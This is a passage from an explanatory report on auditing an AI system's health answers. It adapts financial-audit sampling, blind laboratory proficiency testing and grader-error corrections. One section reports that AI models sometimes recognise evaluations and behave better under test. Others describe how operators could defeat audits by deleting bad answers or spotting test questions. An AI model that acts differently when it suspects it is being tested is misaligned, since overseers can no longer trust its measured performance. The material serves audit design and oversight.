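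The topics used to group errors also have to match the causes of those errors. Factory inspectors can trace a valve to the machine that made it, but nobody has a list of the causes of a language model's errors. If the model misreads "mcg", sorting by medicine may scatter the resulting errors across thyroid tablets, folic acid and vitamin D.

Financial auditors encounter habitual errors too. A clerk who wrongly believes that one supplier is exempt from tax will make the same mistake on every invoice from that supplier. If the auditor finds one of these errors, the company may call it a one-off. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's standard on sampling, an error counts as a one-off, or anomaly, only if it is "demonstrably not representative" of the errors in the population.

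An AI operator who dismisses a false answer about thyroid tablets as a one-off should have to meet the same standard. The auditor can test the explanation by searching the log for every question that contains "mcg" and having a physician grade the answers. Grading 50 answers would take about 17 hours, a quarter of the time needed for the random sample of 200.

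## Drawing the sample: logged answers, announced tests and blind tests

The sample sizes in the earlier calculations protect users only if bad answers are as likely to reach the sample as good ones. The Department of Defense defined a sample as units selected at random "without regard to their quality", and the PCAOB says every item in the population should have a chance to be selected. An inspector in a warehouse of valves can meet both conditions by using random numbers, but an auditor of health answers depends on the operator for the log of answers and may not know what is missing from it.

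### A complete log

Suppose 300 of the week's 10,000 answers are bad, and the operator deletes 200 of them before the auditor arrives. The log now holds 9,800 answers, 100 of them bad. Deleting 2% of the answers has raised the log's chance of passing the 200-answer Z1.4 plan from 45% to 98%. This could happen without any intent to cheat, for example if a filter withdraws an answer a few seconds after the user has read it and keeps no copy.

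An auditor can find such gaps by looking up a random sample of billed requests in the log. If 2% of the requests have no logged answer, a sample of 149 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Each search takes seconds, so this check is much faster than grading.

Operators can also make deletions easier to notice. Companies number their invoices in advance so that a missing one leaves a gap, and an operator could number its answers the same way. It could also send the auditor an hourly cryptographic hash of the log, a short code calculated from the text that stops matching if anyone later edits or deletes an answer. Neither method helps with an answer that the software never logged.

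Auditors can't sample some answers for legitimate privacy reasons. If 2,000 users refuse to share their conversations, the auditor can sample only the other 8,000. If 1% of the visible answers are bad and 5% of the hidden ones are, perhaps because people keep their most complicated medical questions private, the week's true rate is 1.8%. The auditor can't discover this by sampling the visible answers, and should therefore limit the verdict to the 8,000 and publish the number left out.

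Redacting a patient's name does little harm, but a grader who can't see the patient's age, weight or other medicines may be unable to tell whether a dose was right. It would be better to let graders read the full text on the operator's premises, under a duty of confidentiality, and take away only their verdicts.

Sometimes the auditor can't examine a selected answer. In a test of an account balance, the PCAOB has auditors ask whether their conclusion would change if they treated the missing items as wrong. Under the plan that grades 630 answers and allows two bad ones, if two answers are unavailable and the other 628 are good, the week passes whatever the missing answers contained. If three are unavailable, the verdict depends on them, and the auditor has to look for backup copies. The PCAOB also expects auditors to consider whether the reason for a gap suggests fraud or casts doubt on the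 managers' integrity. Replacing a missing answer with another random draw would reward an operator for losing bad answers.

### Random and haphazard selection

For tests of account balances, the PCAOB accepts both random-based and haphazard selection. Its paragraph on tests of controls gives random-based selection as one suitable method and mentions no others. Large audit firms commonly allow haphazard selection anyway, trusting the auditor not to favour any kind of item.

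People find it hard to pick answers without favouring some kinds over others. Suppose half the health answers are short and 0.5% of those are bad, while the other half are long and 5.5% of those are bad. The overall rate of bad answers is 3%. If a tired auditor scrolling through the log picks a short answer four times out of five, the expected rate in the sample is only 1.5%.

| Plan | Week passes, random selection | Week passes, haphazard selection |
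|---|---|---|
| 200 answers, up to 5 bad | 45% | 92% |
| 800 answers, up to 14 bad | 2% | 77% |

Grading four times as many answers nearly eliminates the risk for an auditor who draws them at random, but an auditor who picks them haphazardly still passes the week about three times in four.

An auditor with a numbered electronic log has no excuse for haphazard selection, since drawing a random sample no longer means spending time pulling 60 vouchers out of a storeroom. Someone could still influence the random numbers. To prevent this, the auditor can announce a selection program in advance and seed it with the result of a public lottery held after the log closes. Anyone can then rerun the program and confirm that it picks the same answers.

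The PCAOB also counts systematic selection, such as every hundredth item from a random start, as random-based. This usually works, but it can produce a badly skewed sample from computer logs. If a service sends every tenth request to a faulty server, an auditor who takes every fiftieth answer will draw either all of the sample from that server or none of it.

### Misleading omissions

Even a random sample of claims can't reveal what an answer left out. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a headache. The system replies that ibuprofen relieves headaches, that a usual dose is 200 to 400 milligrams, and that taking it with food is easier on the stomach. A grader would mark all three claims as true, yet the answer is dangerous because it omits that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

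Financial auditors can't find unrecorded items by sampling the records either, so they use another source, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. To find unrecorded debts to suppliers, an auditor can sample payments made after the year ended and check whether the debts belonged in that year's records.

To check text for omissions, a physician can read each sampled question before seeing the system's answer and list whatever a safe answer has to mention. An answer that leaves out at least one item on the list counts as a bad omission. The auditor can use the same sampling formulas as before but set a separate limit for omissions, because the audit's definitions don't count them as falsehoods. If each list takes ten minutes, 630 questions add 105 hours to the 210 that the physician already needs for grading.

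The physician should write the list first because an omission is hard to notice in a fluent answer. The list also has to be short, with only facts that would change what the reader does, because every answer leaves out nearly everything known about its subject. Physicians will sometimes disagree about which facts belong on the list, probably more often than about whether a stated dose is correct.

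The auditor could find particular kinds of omission with less work by using two other sources. One is a reference list of dangerous drug combinations. The auditor could search the log for questions that mention both drugs in a combination and check each answer for the warning. The other is later messages from the same user, which are the counterpart of later payments in a financial audit. If someone asks two weeks later why they bruise so easily, their question may lead the auditor back to the missing warning about ibuprofen. This works only for users who come back, and the auditor would need permission to link their conversations.

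Counting omissions would also weaken the operator's incentive to keep answers short.

### Test samples that laboratories recognise

An auditor can also send the AI system health questions with established answers, as in proficiency testing. This makes grading easier, but the results may not represent the system's ordinary answers if the operator knows which questions are tests. The same problem arises when a laboratory knows which samples are tests.

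In *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977) tested laboratories with urine samples prepared to look like those of drug users. Hospital administrators and methadone centre officials sent the samples to their usual laboratories as though they came from patients. The same laboratories received identical samples by post as part of an official proficiency test. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) summarise a 1977 study of this design. When the samples were blind, laboratories more often missed substances that were present and more often reported substances that were absent.

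The best numbers come from tests for lead in blood. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) disguised portions of up to 72 prepared batches of blood as patients' specimens and sent them to up to 42 certified laboratories, which also received portions of the same batches openly as tests. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater.

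The laboratories got 4.5% of the open samples wrong and 17.7% of the blind ones. In the study's first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on the two kinds of sample. Seven of the 22 passed the open test but scored below the 80% pass mark on the blind samples.

Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts with open samples, but consider most of the differences clinically insignificant. Extra care may not explain the whole gap, because a disguised sample also goes through the laboratory's ordinary reception and paperwork, where other errors can occur. Those errors also affect patients. Anyone who relied on the open results would have underestimated the error rate by a factor of almost four.

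United States law forbids laboratories from giving proficiency test samples special treatment. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, a laboratory must test them alongside its patients' samples, with its usual staff and methods, and may repeat a test only as often as it would for a patient. It must not compare results with other laboratories before the reporting deadline or send the sample to another laboratory for analysis. A laboratory that intentionally does the latter can lose its certificate for at least a year.

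These rules translate well to AI. An operator should answer test questions with the same configuration that users get, including the same amount of reasoning, and should not generate ten answers and submit the best. Passing a test question to a human expert or a larger model would be equivalent to referral, unless the system does the same with similar questions from users. But the rules are hard to enforce while the operator can tell which questions are tests.

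### Blind tests in practice

Blind testing is rare even where people agree that it works. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE) cites a 2014 survey in which 98% of forensic laboratories reported running some kind of proficiency test but only 10% ran blind ones, a share that had not changed in a decade.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, has one of the better documented blind testing programmes. Hundl and colleagues report that its quality staff submitted 973 tests disguised as real cases between September 2015 and December 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them by the end of the period and recognised 51 of those 901, or about 6%, as tests.

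Analysts noticed very small clues, such as handwriting too neat for a police officer, consecutive case numbers on a batch of blood kits, and fingerprints in places where nobody would hold a crowbar. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. The quality staff began writing with their other hand and obtained real drugs and guns that the police had been about to destroy. Analysts won a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test and paid a dollar for a false alarm.

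All 901 completed cases counted as satisfactory, but some of the criteria were lenient. A case could count as satisfactory even if the database search failed to list the person who had left the fingerprint, since the examiner couldn't choose a name that wasn't listed. Gardner and Neuman (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, found that when the database contained the right person, only 41.7% of searches listed them. The examiners made no false identifications, but they did make other kinds of error. Blind questions to an AI system would similarly test its search tools and reference sources as well as the model.

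The people who prepare the tests make mistakes too. In Houston, an analyst got an unexpected result from a supposedly pure cocaine sample. The result was right, because the quality staff had contaminated the sample with methamphetamine. When an AI system's answer differs from the answer key, the auditor should check the key before recording the answer as false.

A blind test also needs samples that don't contain the substance being tested for. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) included drug-free urine among the open and blind samples they sent to 50 commercial laboratories for *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 of 317 samples in the Houston programme were negative for alcohol. A blind test of health answers similarly needs questions about pairs of medicines that are safe together.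 If every question concerned a dangerous pair, a system that warned against all combinations would score perfectly.

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* says that Houston started its programme without a substantial budget increase, but that smaller laboratories without a quality division would find it hard to copy. Blood samples for the toxicology section cost about $29,000 in 2018, compared with $1,765 for its ordinary proficiency tests. No other section spent more than $400 on supplies that year. The main cost was labour, and Hundl and colleagues suggest at least two full-time staff. An auditor of text needs no physical test materials, so nearly all of the cost would be the labour of writing convincing questions.

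### Models that recognise tests

The operator of an AI system can treat a test differently from ordinary use, and in some cases so can the model. This makes AI systems more like a clerk, who may stamp every invoice only during an audit, than like a bolt, which has the same crack whether or not anyone inspects it.

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have reported that their models sometimes recognise evaluations, for example by writing in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. In some experiments, the models behaved better when they did so. Most of this evidence comes from tests of harmful or deceptive behaviour, so it doesn't establish that a model answers questions about insulin more accurately when they look like exam questions. But an auditor can't rule this out. A model could do better on exam-style questions without intending to deceive, because its training contained many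 of them.

The effect on an audit depends on how often the system or its operator recognises the questions as tests. Suppose a system gives bad answers to 3% of ordinary questions and 1% of recognised ones.

| Share of test questions recognised | Error rate the auditor measures | Chance of passing the 200-answer plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 45% |
| 6%, as in Houston | 2.9% | 48% |
| 50% | 2% | 79% |
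| All, as in an announced test | 1% | 98% |

A disguise therefore doesn't have to be perfect. If a system recognises only one test question in 17, the result barely changes.

A model might recognize a text test from signs such as perfect punctuation, a question with exactly one checkable answer, or 200 questions from one new account in an hour. The auditor can adapt real questions, keeping their spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and spread them over many accounts and several days. To check the disguise, the auditor could mix 100 test questions with 100 real ones and ask another copy of the model to pick out the tests. If it is right about half the time, it is guessing. A high score would be a warning, though not proof, since a model that can spot tests on request may not do so unprompted.

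The system must also have no access to the answers. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* describes a 2016 report in which a council of scientists advising the US president recommended that neither the examiner nor anyone the examiner deals with should know the correct result. An AI system that searches the web does not meet this condition if somebody has published the questions with their answers.

Laboratory precautions therefore fit any test whose questions the auditor supplies. Factory rules are adequate for answers already in a sealed log, because nobody can improve an answer after the user has received it. But an operator who knows in advance which week the auditor will examine can run a slower, more careful configuration that week. The PCAOB says auditors testing a control should ideally be able to select items from the whole period under audit. So an auditor of a year's health answers should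 choose the week, or the individual answers, after the year has ended.

### Sampling the log or sending blind questions

| | Random sample from the log | Blind questions |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The share of real answers that were bad | How the system answers questions the auditor chose |
| Grading | A physician researches every answer | A grader compares answers with a prepared key |
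| Privacy | Graders read real people's health questions | No user's data involved |
| What it misses | Deleted answers, rare topics | Problems the auditor didn't think of |
| How an operator could defeat it | By removing bad answers | By recognising the questions |

Only the log can support a statement about what users were told. Blind questions can't, because the auditor chooses them and they may be harder or easier than the questions users ask. But blind questions work much better for rare topics. When the system got all 50 of the week's thyroid questions wrong, the auditor needed about 600 random answers from the log to be fairly sure of seeing one of those errors. An auditor who suspected the problem could expose it with a single blind question. Even if the system got only one in ten thyroid questions wrong, asking 29 of them would give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing at least one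 wrong answer.

Whether blind testing takes more time than grading logged answers depends on how often the auditor can reuse the questions. Grading 200 logged answers takes a physician about 67 hours every round. If writing a blind question and verifying its answer takes an hour, and comparing a response with the key takes five minutes, the first round of 200 takes about 217 hours and each later round about 17. The two methods have then taken the same total time after four rounds, but by that point the questions may have leaked or become familiar. The key also covers only the facts the auditor thought to include, and checking everything else in each answer would take most of the 20 minutes needed to grade a logged one.

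An auditor who has the resources for both should base the weekly verdict on the log and save blind questions for dangerous topics, known omissions and suspicions of special handling. The auditor knows when each blind question was asked and how the system answered, so can also search for these exchanges in the operator's log to test whether it is complete. If the system answered a blind question about insulin wrongly and the log has no record of it, the missing record is more serious than the false answer, because the weekly verdict depends on the log.

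## Checking the graders: proficiency testing and inspection error

Nearly every calculation so far has assumed that the physician who grades the health answers is always right. If the physician misses 20% of bad answers and wrongly marks 2% of good ones as bad, a system with 1% bad answers passes the 200-answer Z1.4 plan only about half the time, instead of 98% of the time. Laboratories use proficiency tests to measure such errors. These tests are a good way to check an AI system's graders, though they are poor at measuring how often the system itself is wrong.

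### One round of a proficiency test

ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organisations that run proficiency tests, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics. In the current edition of ISO 13528, which ISO (2022) describes as a minor revision of the 2015 text, participants can be laboratories, inspection bodies or individuals.

*The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) sets out the steps of a round. The organiser prepares a batch of material similar to what the laboratories normally analyse, checks that portions of it don't differ in any way that matters, and sends them out. Each laboratory analyses its portion and reports a result by a deadline. The organiser then scores the results, tells each laboratory how it did and offers advice to those that did badly. Nobody outside the organising body learns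 the correct value until after the deadline.

That correct value is called the assigned value, and ISO gives five ways to establish it. The organiser can add a measured amount of a substance to clean material, use material that already has a certified value, or have one laboratory measure the batch by a reference method. The organiser can also use a consensus among expert laboratories or among the participants.

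The usual score is

$$z=\frac{x-x_{pt}}{\sigma_{pt}}$$

where $x$ is the laboratory's result, $x_{pt}$ is the assigned value and $\sigma_{pt}$ is the standard deviation for proficiency assessment. This last quantity doesn't have to come from the results. The organiser can instead decide how large an error is tolerable and divide it by 3.

For example, American rules let a laboratory's result for lead in blood be wrong by 2 micrograms per decilitre, or by 10% if that is more. (This is half the 4-microgram margin in Parsons and colleagues' comparison of open and blind samples.) If the assigned value is 10, the tolerable error is 2 and $\sigma_{pt}$ is 2/3. A laboratory that reports 11.5 scores

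$$z=\frac{11.5-10}{2/3}=2.25$$

Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network of analytical laboratories, gives the conventional limits. A score of up to 2 in either direction is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 is a warning, and one of 3 or more is unsatisfactory. The laboratory in the example gets a warning. If competent laboratories' results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_{pt}$, about one result in 22 will be beyond 2 by chance, and about one in 370 will be beyond 3.

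The organiser may also be unsure of the assigned value. If its standard uncertainty is more than 0.3 times $\sigma_{pt}$, Eurachem recommends a modified score, z′, which includes that uncertainty in the denominator. With an uncertainty of 0.4, the same laboratory scores

$$z'=\frac{1.5}{\sqrt{(2/3)^2+0.4^2}}=1.93$$

The result is now satisfactory, because part of the gap could be the organiser's own error.

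### The pass mark for American laboratories

Clinical laboratories in the United States follow the rules in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations. The current version comes mostly from the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022), whose main changes took effect in 2025. For most tests, the organiser must send at least five samples in each of three rounds a year.

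eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories* usually sets the pass mark at 80%, or four correct results out of five. The pass mark is 100% for blood groups and for checks that donated blood is compatible with a patient's. A laboratory that doesn't return its results normally scores zero.

A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, has performed "unsuccessfully". The first time this happens, the regulator may require training or technical help instead of imposing sanctions. The eCFR rules out this alternative if patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record, or it can't show that it has tried to correct the problem. If the regulator suspends or limits a laboratory's certificate for this reason, the restriction lasts at least six months, and the laboratory has to pass two rounds in a row before it can return.

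### The AI system as the laboratory

Suppose an organiser sends the audited system five health questions with established answers, three times a year, and requires four correct answers in each round.

| True share of bad answers | Chance of passing a round |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 30% | 53% |

The test hardly distinguishes a system with 1% bad answers from one with 5%. A system that gets one answer in five wrong has only a 17% chance of failing two of its first three rounds. Even a perfect score is weak evidence. Five correct answers can't rule out an error rate of 45% at a 5% risk, and 15 correct answers, a full year's worth, can't rule out 18%. To support a limit of 1%, the organiser would need 299 correct answers in a row, which would take 20 years at this pace.

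Raising the pass mark to 100%, as is done for blood groups, doesn't help much. A system that gives bad answers 5% of the time would still pass 77% of rounds.

Small rounds make more sense for laboratories because a faulty instrument is often wrong every time. If a machine reads 30% too high, all five results will probably be too high. Thompson and colleagues warn that a laboratory with no external check could work for a long time with serious biases. Five samples are enough to find many of these biases. A few questions can likewise expose a suspected fault in an AI system, such as misreading "mcg", but measuring the overall rate of bad answers requires a much larger sample.

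### Testing the graders

In the second use, the graders take the test. ISO says its procedures may also suit expert judgments, if the organiser can objectively compare those judgments with an independent value or a consensus. A physician's or a model's ratings of answers as good or bad fit that description.

The z-score doesn't work for such verdicts. It divides a numerical difference by $\sigma_{pt}$, which ISO limits to results on a numerical scale, and there is no numerical difference between "true" and "false". American rules score many yes-or-no tests by the share of correct results, but that can be misleading for graders. If a test contains 99 good answers and one bad one, a grader who approves everything scores 99%.

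The organiser should instead calculate a miss rate, the share of bad answers the grader approves, and a false-alarm rate, the share of good answers the grader marks as bad. The test needs plenty of both kinds of answer, but far more good ones, because most answers in a real log are good and even a low false-alarm rate produces many errors. Ruling out a miss rate of 20% at a 5% risk takes 14 bad answers with no misses, while ruling out a false-alarm rate of 1% takes 299 good answers with no false alarms.

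The American test for people who examine Pap smears, a screening test for cervical cancer, is probably the closest existing model. Each examiner takes a ten-slide test once a year, with 10 points for each correct reading, and needs 90 to pass. A doctor whose only mistake is reading a serious lesion as normal gets −5 points for that slide, scores 85 and fails. A doctor whose only mistake is reading a normal slide as a lesion gets 0 for it, scores 90 and passes. After two failures, someone must re-examine every new slide the examiner reads. After a third, the examiner must stop reading slides and take at least 35 hours of further training.

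A test for graders could use the same scoring, so that approving one potentially fatal dose would fail a grader but questioning one good answer about sleep would not. The points would determine who may grade, but the auditor would still need the miss and false-alarm rates to adjust the sampling plan.

ISO warns that a substance added to a sample is often easier to extract than the same substance occurring naturally. Similarly, a falsehood that an auditor typed into a good answer may be easier to notice than one the AI system generated, so it would be better to test graders with bad answers from earlier audits of the same system. ISO also warns that participants may recognise certified material. A model grader could likewise recognise the test if its training data included it, so the organiser should keep the answers private.

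Graders, like laboratories, may take extra care when they know they are being tested. Thompson and colleagues say that test organisers mostly can't detect or prevent this. But an auditor can reduce the problem by mixing a few test answers into each week's ordinary grading.

### When the agreed answer is false

To score a grader, the organiser has to know which answers are bad. American laboratory rules usually require at least 80% of ten or more referee laboratories, or at least 80% of all participants, to agree on the correct result. For blood groups, all the referees or 95% of the participants must agree.

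Consensus works well when people make mistakes independently. If each of ten referees has a 10% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong, the chance that eight or more get it wrong is less than one in a million. But if all ten learned from the same outdated textbook, that chance may be close to 10%. In 1980 most stomach specialists would probably have rejected the claim that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers, so a grader scored against their consensus would have lost marks for correctly accepting it.

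Ten model graders may be no better than one, because they learned from much of the same text. Using ten copies of one model is even worse. Klie and colleagues similarly point out that machine learning datasets labeled by people can contain a noticeable share of errors even when the annotators agree closely.

Requiring consensus can also make a test too easy. If neither the referees nor the participants reach 80% agreement, the organiser may leave the sample ungraded. In a test of graders, that would remove the answers they are most likely to misjudge, so their test scores would overstate their accuracy in the audit.

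ISO (2022) says that setting assigned values independently of the participants' results generally has advantages. In the Pap smear test, for example, three pathologists must agree on every slide, and a biopsy must also confirm any diagnosis of cancer or precancer. For a claim about a dose, the equivalent of the biopsy is the medicine's official label, which the organiser can check independently of the graders. Many health claims have no such document. For those, the organiser should record the evidence behind each verdict so that a grader who disagrees can challenge it.

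### What grading errors do to the sampling plan

Let $p$ be the true share of bad answers, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The grader marks as bad the bad answers that they don't miss, plus the good answers that they get wrong, so the observed rate is

$$q=p(1-m)+(1-p)f$$

With 1% bad answers, a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, this gives

$$q=0.01\times0.8+0.99\times0.02=0.0278$$

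or about 2.8%. If the physician graded all 10,000 answers, they would mark 278 as bad, and 198 of those would be good. By the Poisson formula, the grading errors change the results of the Z1.4 plan with 200 answers and up to 5 bad as follows.

| True share of bad answers | Observed share | Passes with a perfect grader | Passes with this grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% | 79% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 98% | 52% |
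| 2% | 3.6% | 79% | 29% |
| 3% | 4.3% | 45% | 14% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 7% | 2% |

A system that never gives a bad answer fails about one week in five. Under the 299-answer test, which allows no bad answers, it would pass only 0.2% of the time.

These errors mostly hurt the operator, because false alarms outnumber misses when bad answers are rare. A grader who misses some bad answers but raises no false alarms helps the operator instead. With a miss rate of 20%, a week in which 3% of answers are bad passes 65% of the time instead of 45%.

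A larger sample doesn't reduce these errors, which are part of nonsampling risk. The PCAOB says that planning, supervision and a well-run firm can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level, and its audit risk model assumes that they have. That assumption may be reasonable when checking a payment for an approval, but it is much less safe when checking whether two medicines interact. An auditor of text should therefore measure the graders' errors before relying on any of these formulas.

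### Correcting the count

If the auditor knows $m$ and $f$, rearranging the formula for $q$ gives the true rate:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For an observed rate of 2.78%, it gives 0.0078/0.78, or 1%.

The formula works poorly on small samples. If the physician marks 5 of 200 answers as bad, the corrected rate is 0.64%. If they mark 3, it is −0.64%, which is impossible, so the auditor can only report zero. The correction also makes the estimate less precise. At a true rate of 1%, the auditor would need about 900 answers from this grader to match the precision of 200 from a perfect grader.

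The corrected rate is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If a grader wrongly marks 10 of 500 good test answers as bad, the measured false-alarm rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.6%. With an observed rate of 2.78% and the same miss rate, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give a corrected rate of 2.3%, while a false-alarm rate of 3% would make the corrected rate negative again.

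Finally, the formula assumes that graders make errors as often in the audit as in the test. A physician who catches every falsehood about paracetamol may miss many about rare drugs. If the miss and false-alarm rates add up to 100%, the grader flags true statements as often as false ones, which is no better than chance, and the formula divides by zero.

An auditor can instead choose a sampling plan that allows for the grader's errors. With a perfect grader, a sample of 134 answers with up to 3 bad ones allowed was enough to tell a week with 1% bad answers from one with 5%. The grader with a 20% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate would mark 2.8% and 5.9% of answers bad in those weeks. Telling these rates apart at the same risks takes a larger sample, and 381 answers with up to 16 marked bad would be enough.

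Less physician time is needed if a second physician rechecks every answer that the first marks as bad. If the second physician is reliable, this removes the false alarms and leaves only the misses, so the measured rates of bad answers in the two weeks would be 0.8% and 4%. A sample of 168 answers, with up to 3 bad ones allowed, is then enough. Rechecking takes the second physician two to three hours a week on average and saves the first physician 71 hours.

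Rechecking only the answers marked as bad can't find misses, so on its own it favours the operator. Checking approved answers at random would find misses slowly. In a week with 1% bad answers, only about one approved answer in 490 is a miss, so the second physician would need to read about 1,450 approved answers to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Test answers measure the miss rate much faster. Grading 50 known bad answers takes the first physician about 17 hours. If they miss 10, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 10% to 34%. A cautious auditor can assume that the grader misses a third of bad answers and grade 201 answers instead of 168. This keeps the risk of passing a week with 5% bad answers at 10%.

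### How accurate model graders are

A language model can grade answers far more cheaply than a physician, but published accuracy figures are hard to apply to an audit. The fact-checking tools that Zhao and colleagues compared in 2025 matched the majority human judgment on 70% to 89% of facts from biographies. Graders built on newer models may well do better, and health claims may be harder or easier to check than facts from biographies.

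A single agreement figure also doesn't separate misses from false alarms. If a tool with 89% agreement misjudged 11% of false claims and 11% of true claims, a log with 1% false claims would appear to have nearly 12% false claims. The annotators' majority verdict is a consensus value too, so some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes.

The false-alarm rate is higher when counted by answer than by claim. In an answer with 20 true claims, a tool with an 11% false-alarm rate per claim has a 90% chance of marking at least one as false, if its errors are independent. To wrongly mark only 2% of such answers, a model grader can mark no more than about one true claim in a thousand as false.

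The same problem affects the error rates that AI companies publish. For example, a model grader reportedly produced the 0.8% rate of false claims for GPT-5.2. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would produce the same figure even if every claim were true. The real error rate could also be higher if the grader missed many falsehoods. Companies should publish the grader's miss and false-alarm rates alongside these figures.

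A model grader may also share the audited system's mistakes, so its miss rate could be much lower on falsehoods that an auditor invented than on the system's own errors. This is another reason to test graders on bad answers from earlier audits.

Model graders seem most useful for deciding which answers a physician should read. Suppose a model checks all 10,000 answers, misses 20% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It flags 278 answers, and a physician who reads them all, which takes about 93 hours, will find 80 of the week's 100 bad answers. A random sample of 278 would contain about three. The operator can correct those 80 answers and warn the users who received them. But the auditor can't base the week's verdict on the 80 without knowing the model's miss rate, because a model that missed 80% of the bad answers would lead the physician to only 20 and make the week look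 better.

### Claims nobody can verify

Graders can't honestly give some answers either verdict. When auditors test controls, they ordinarily count an item they can't examine as a deviation. This rule gives companies a reason to keep their paperwork, and it should give AI operators a reason to have their systems cite evidence a grader can check.

If 1% of the week's answers are bad and another 2% can't be verified, the rule lowers the week's chance of passing the 200-answer plan from 98% to 45%. The auditor should therefore ask why a grader couldn't verify an answer before counting it as bad.

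If the evidence exists but the grader couldn't get it, the auditor should look for another way to check. For example, a physician without access to a medical journal can ask a library for the article. If the operator deleted a photograph that the answer depended on, nobody can recover the evidence. Counting the answer as bad is then fair, because the operator controlled the photograph.

Sometimes no one has the evidence to settle a question. If researchers disagree about whether magnesium improves sleep, the statement "magnesium improves sleep" claims more than anyone knows, and the grading rules can reasonably classify it as false. A grader can check and approve the statement "Studies of magnesium and sleep have had mixed results." Grading this way rewards an AI system for expressing the right amount of doubt. An operator could abuse it by making the system vague about everything, so the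 grading rules should also mark an answer as bad if it expresses doubt about something well established, such as that antibiotics don't cure colds.

Predictions about one person, such as "your rash should clear up by Friday", are harder to grade. The grader can't know what happened to the rash, but can check whether such rashes usually clear up that quickly. If the answer gives too little detail to check even that, the prediction should count as unverifiable.

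As with missing answers, the auditor needs to investigate unverifiable answers only if they could change the verdict. Suppose the sample of 200 contains three bad answers and four unverifiable ones. The week passes with three bad answers but fails with seven, so the auditor has to look into the four. Confirming that two of them are good is enough to pass the week, because at most five answers can then be bad.

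American rules for testing laboratories on parasites exclude from the scoring any parasite that the referee laboratories find only in rare numbers. This is fair to the laboratories, which aren't responsible for an ambiguous sample. But a test for graders should include unverifiable answers, because graders will meet them in the log and may be tempted to guess. The proficiency test for Pap smears is a better model. One of its four possible readings is "unsatisfactory for diagnosis", and every set must include at least one slide for which that reading is correct. A test for graders could likewise include some answers that nobody can verify, with full marks only for graders who say so.

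## What happens after a pass or a failure

A factory whose valves fail inspection can repair them before anyone installs them, but an operator that fails an audit of last week's health answers can't correct them before use, because users have already read them. AI audits therefore need a remedy to replace repair. Rules that tighten or relax inspection according to a supplier's record carry over more easily, though they work slowly.

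### Switching between plans

Inspectors using Z1.4 start every supplier on normal inspection and then follow a set of switching rules. The Department of Defense gave them in this form in 1989:

| Current inspection | What triggers a change | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Two rejections within five consecutive lots or fewer | Tightened inspection |
| Tightened | Five acceptances in a row | Normal inspection |
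| Tightened | Five rejections in total | Suspension until the supplier takes corrective action, then tightened inspection |
| Normal | Ten acceptances in a row, few enough bad units in those samples, steady production, and a decision that less inspection is desirable | Reduced inspection |
| Reduced | A rejection, a borderline sample, irregular production or another good reason | Normal inspection |

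Under tightened inspection, the auditor of the health log still grades 200 answers, but the acceptance number drops from 5 to 3. If 3% of the answers are bad, the auditor expects 6 in the sample, and the chance of passing falls from 45% to

$$e^{-6}(1+6+18+36)=0.15$$

The rules have a much larger effect over many weeks. The last column below assumes that the error rate never changes.

| True share of bad answers | Passes, normal | Passes, tightened | Average time until suspension |
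|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 86% | More than 400 years |
| 2% | 79% | 43% | 22 weeks |
| 3% | 45% | 15% | 10 weeks |
| 5% | 7% | 1% | 7 weeks |

No single sample of 200 could distinguish 1% from 2% this well. ISO therefore says that the concept of an AQL applies only within a scheme with switching and suspension rules, so an operator that advertises "AQL 1%" based on one good week is misusing the term.

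These rules are slow to stop a bad operator. Even one that fails every week keeps operating until the seventh week, after two failures under normal inspection and five under tightened inspection. If 5% of its answers are bad, users receive about 3,500 bad answers in that time. Daily lots would shorten the delay to seven days, but the auditor would have to grade 125 answers a day. Even seven days is too long for potentially fatal advice, so one confirmed case should be enough to suspend the system for that subject.

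Reduced inspection carries the opposite risk, that the auditor will miss a rise in errors. In the military tables, the sample for the health log shrinks to 80 answers. A week passes with up to 4 bad answers, but 3 or 4 return the operator to normal inspection the following week. A week with 3% bad answers passes 90% of the time. So if an operator earns reduced inspection and then makes a change that triples its error rate to 3%, the auditor will probably pass the first bad week.

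### Skipping whole weeks

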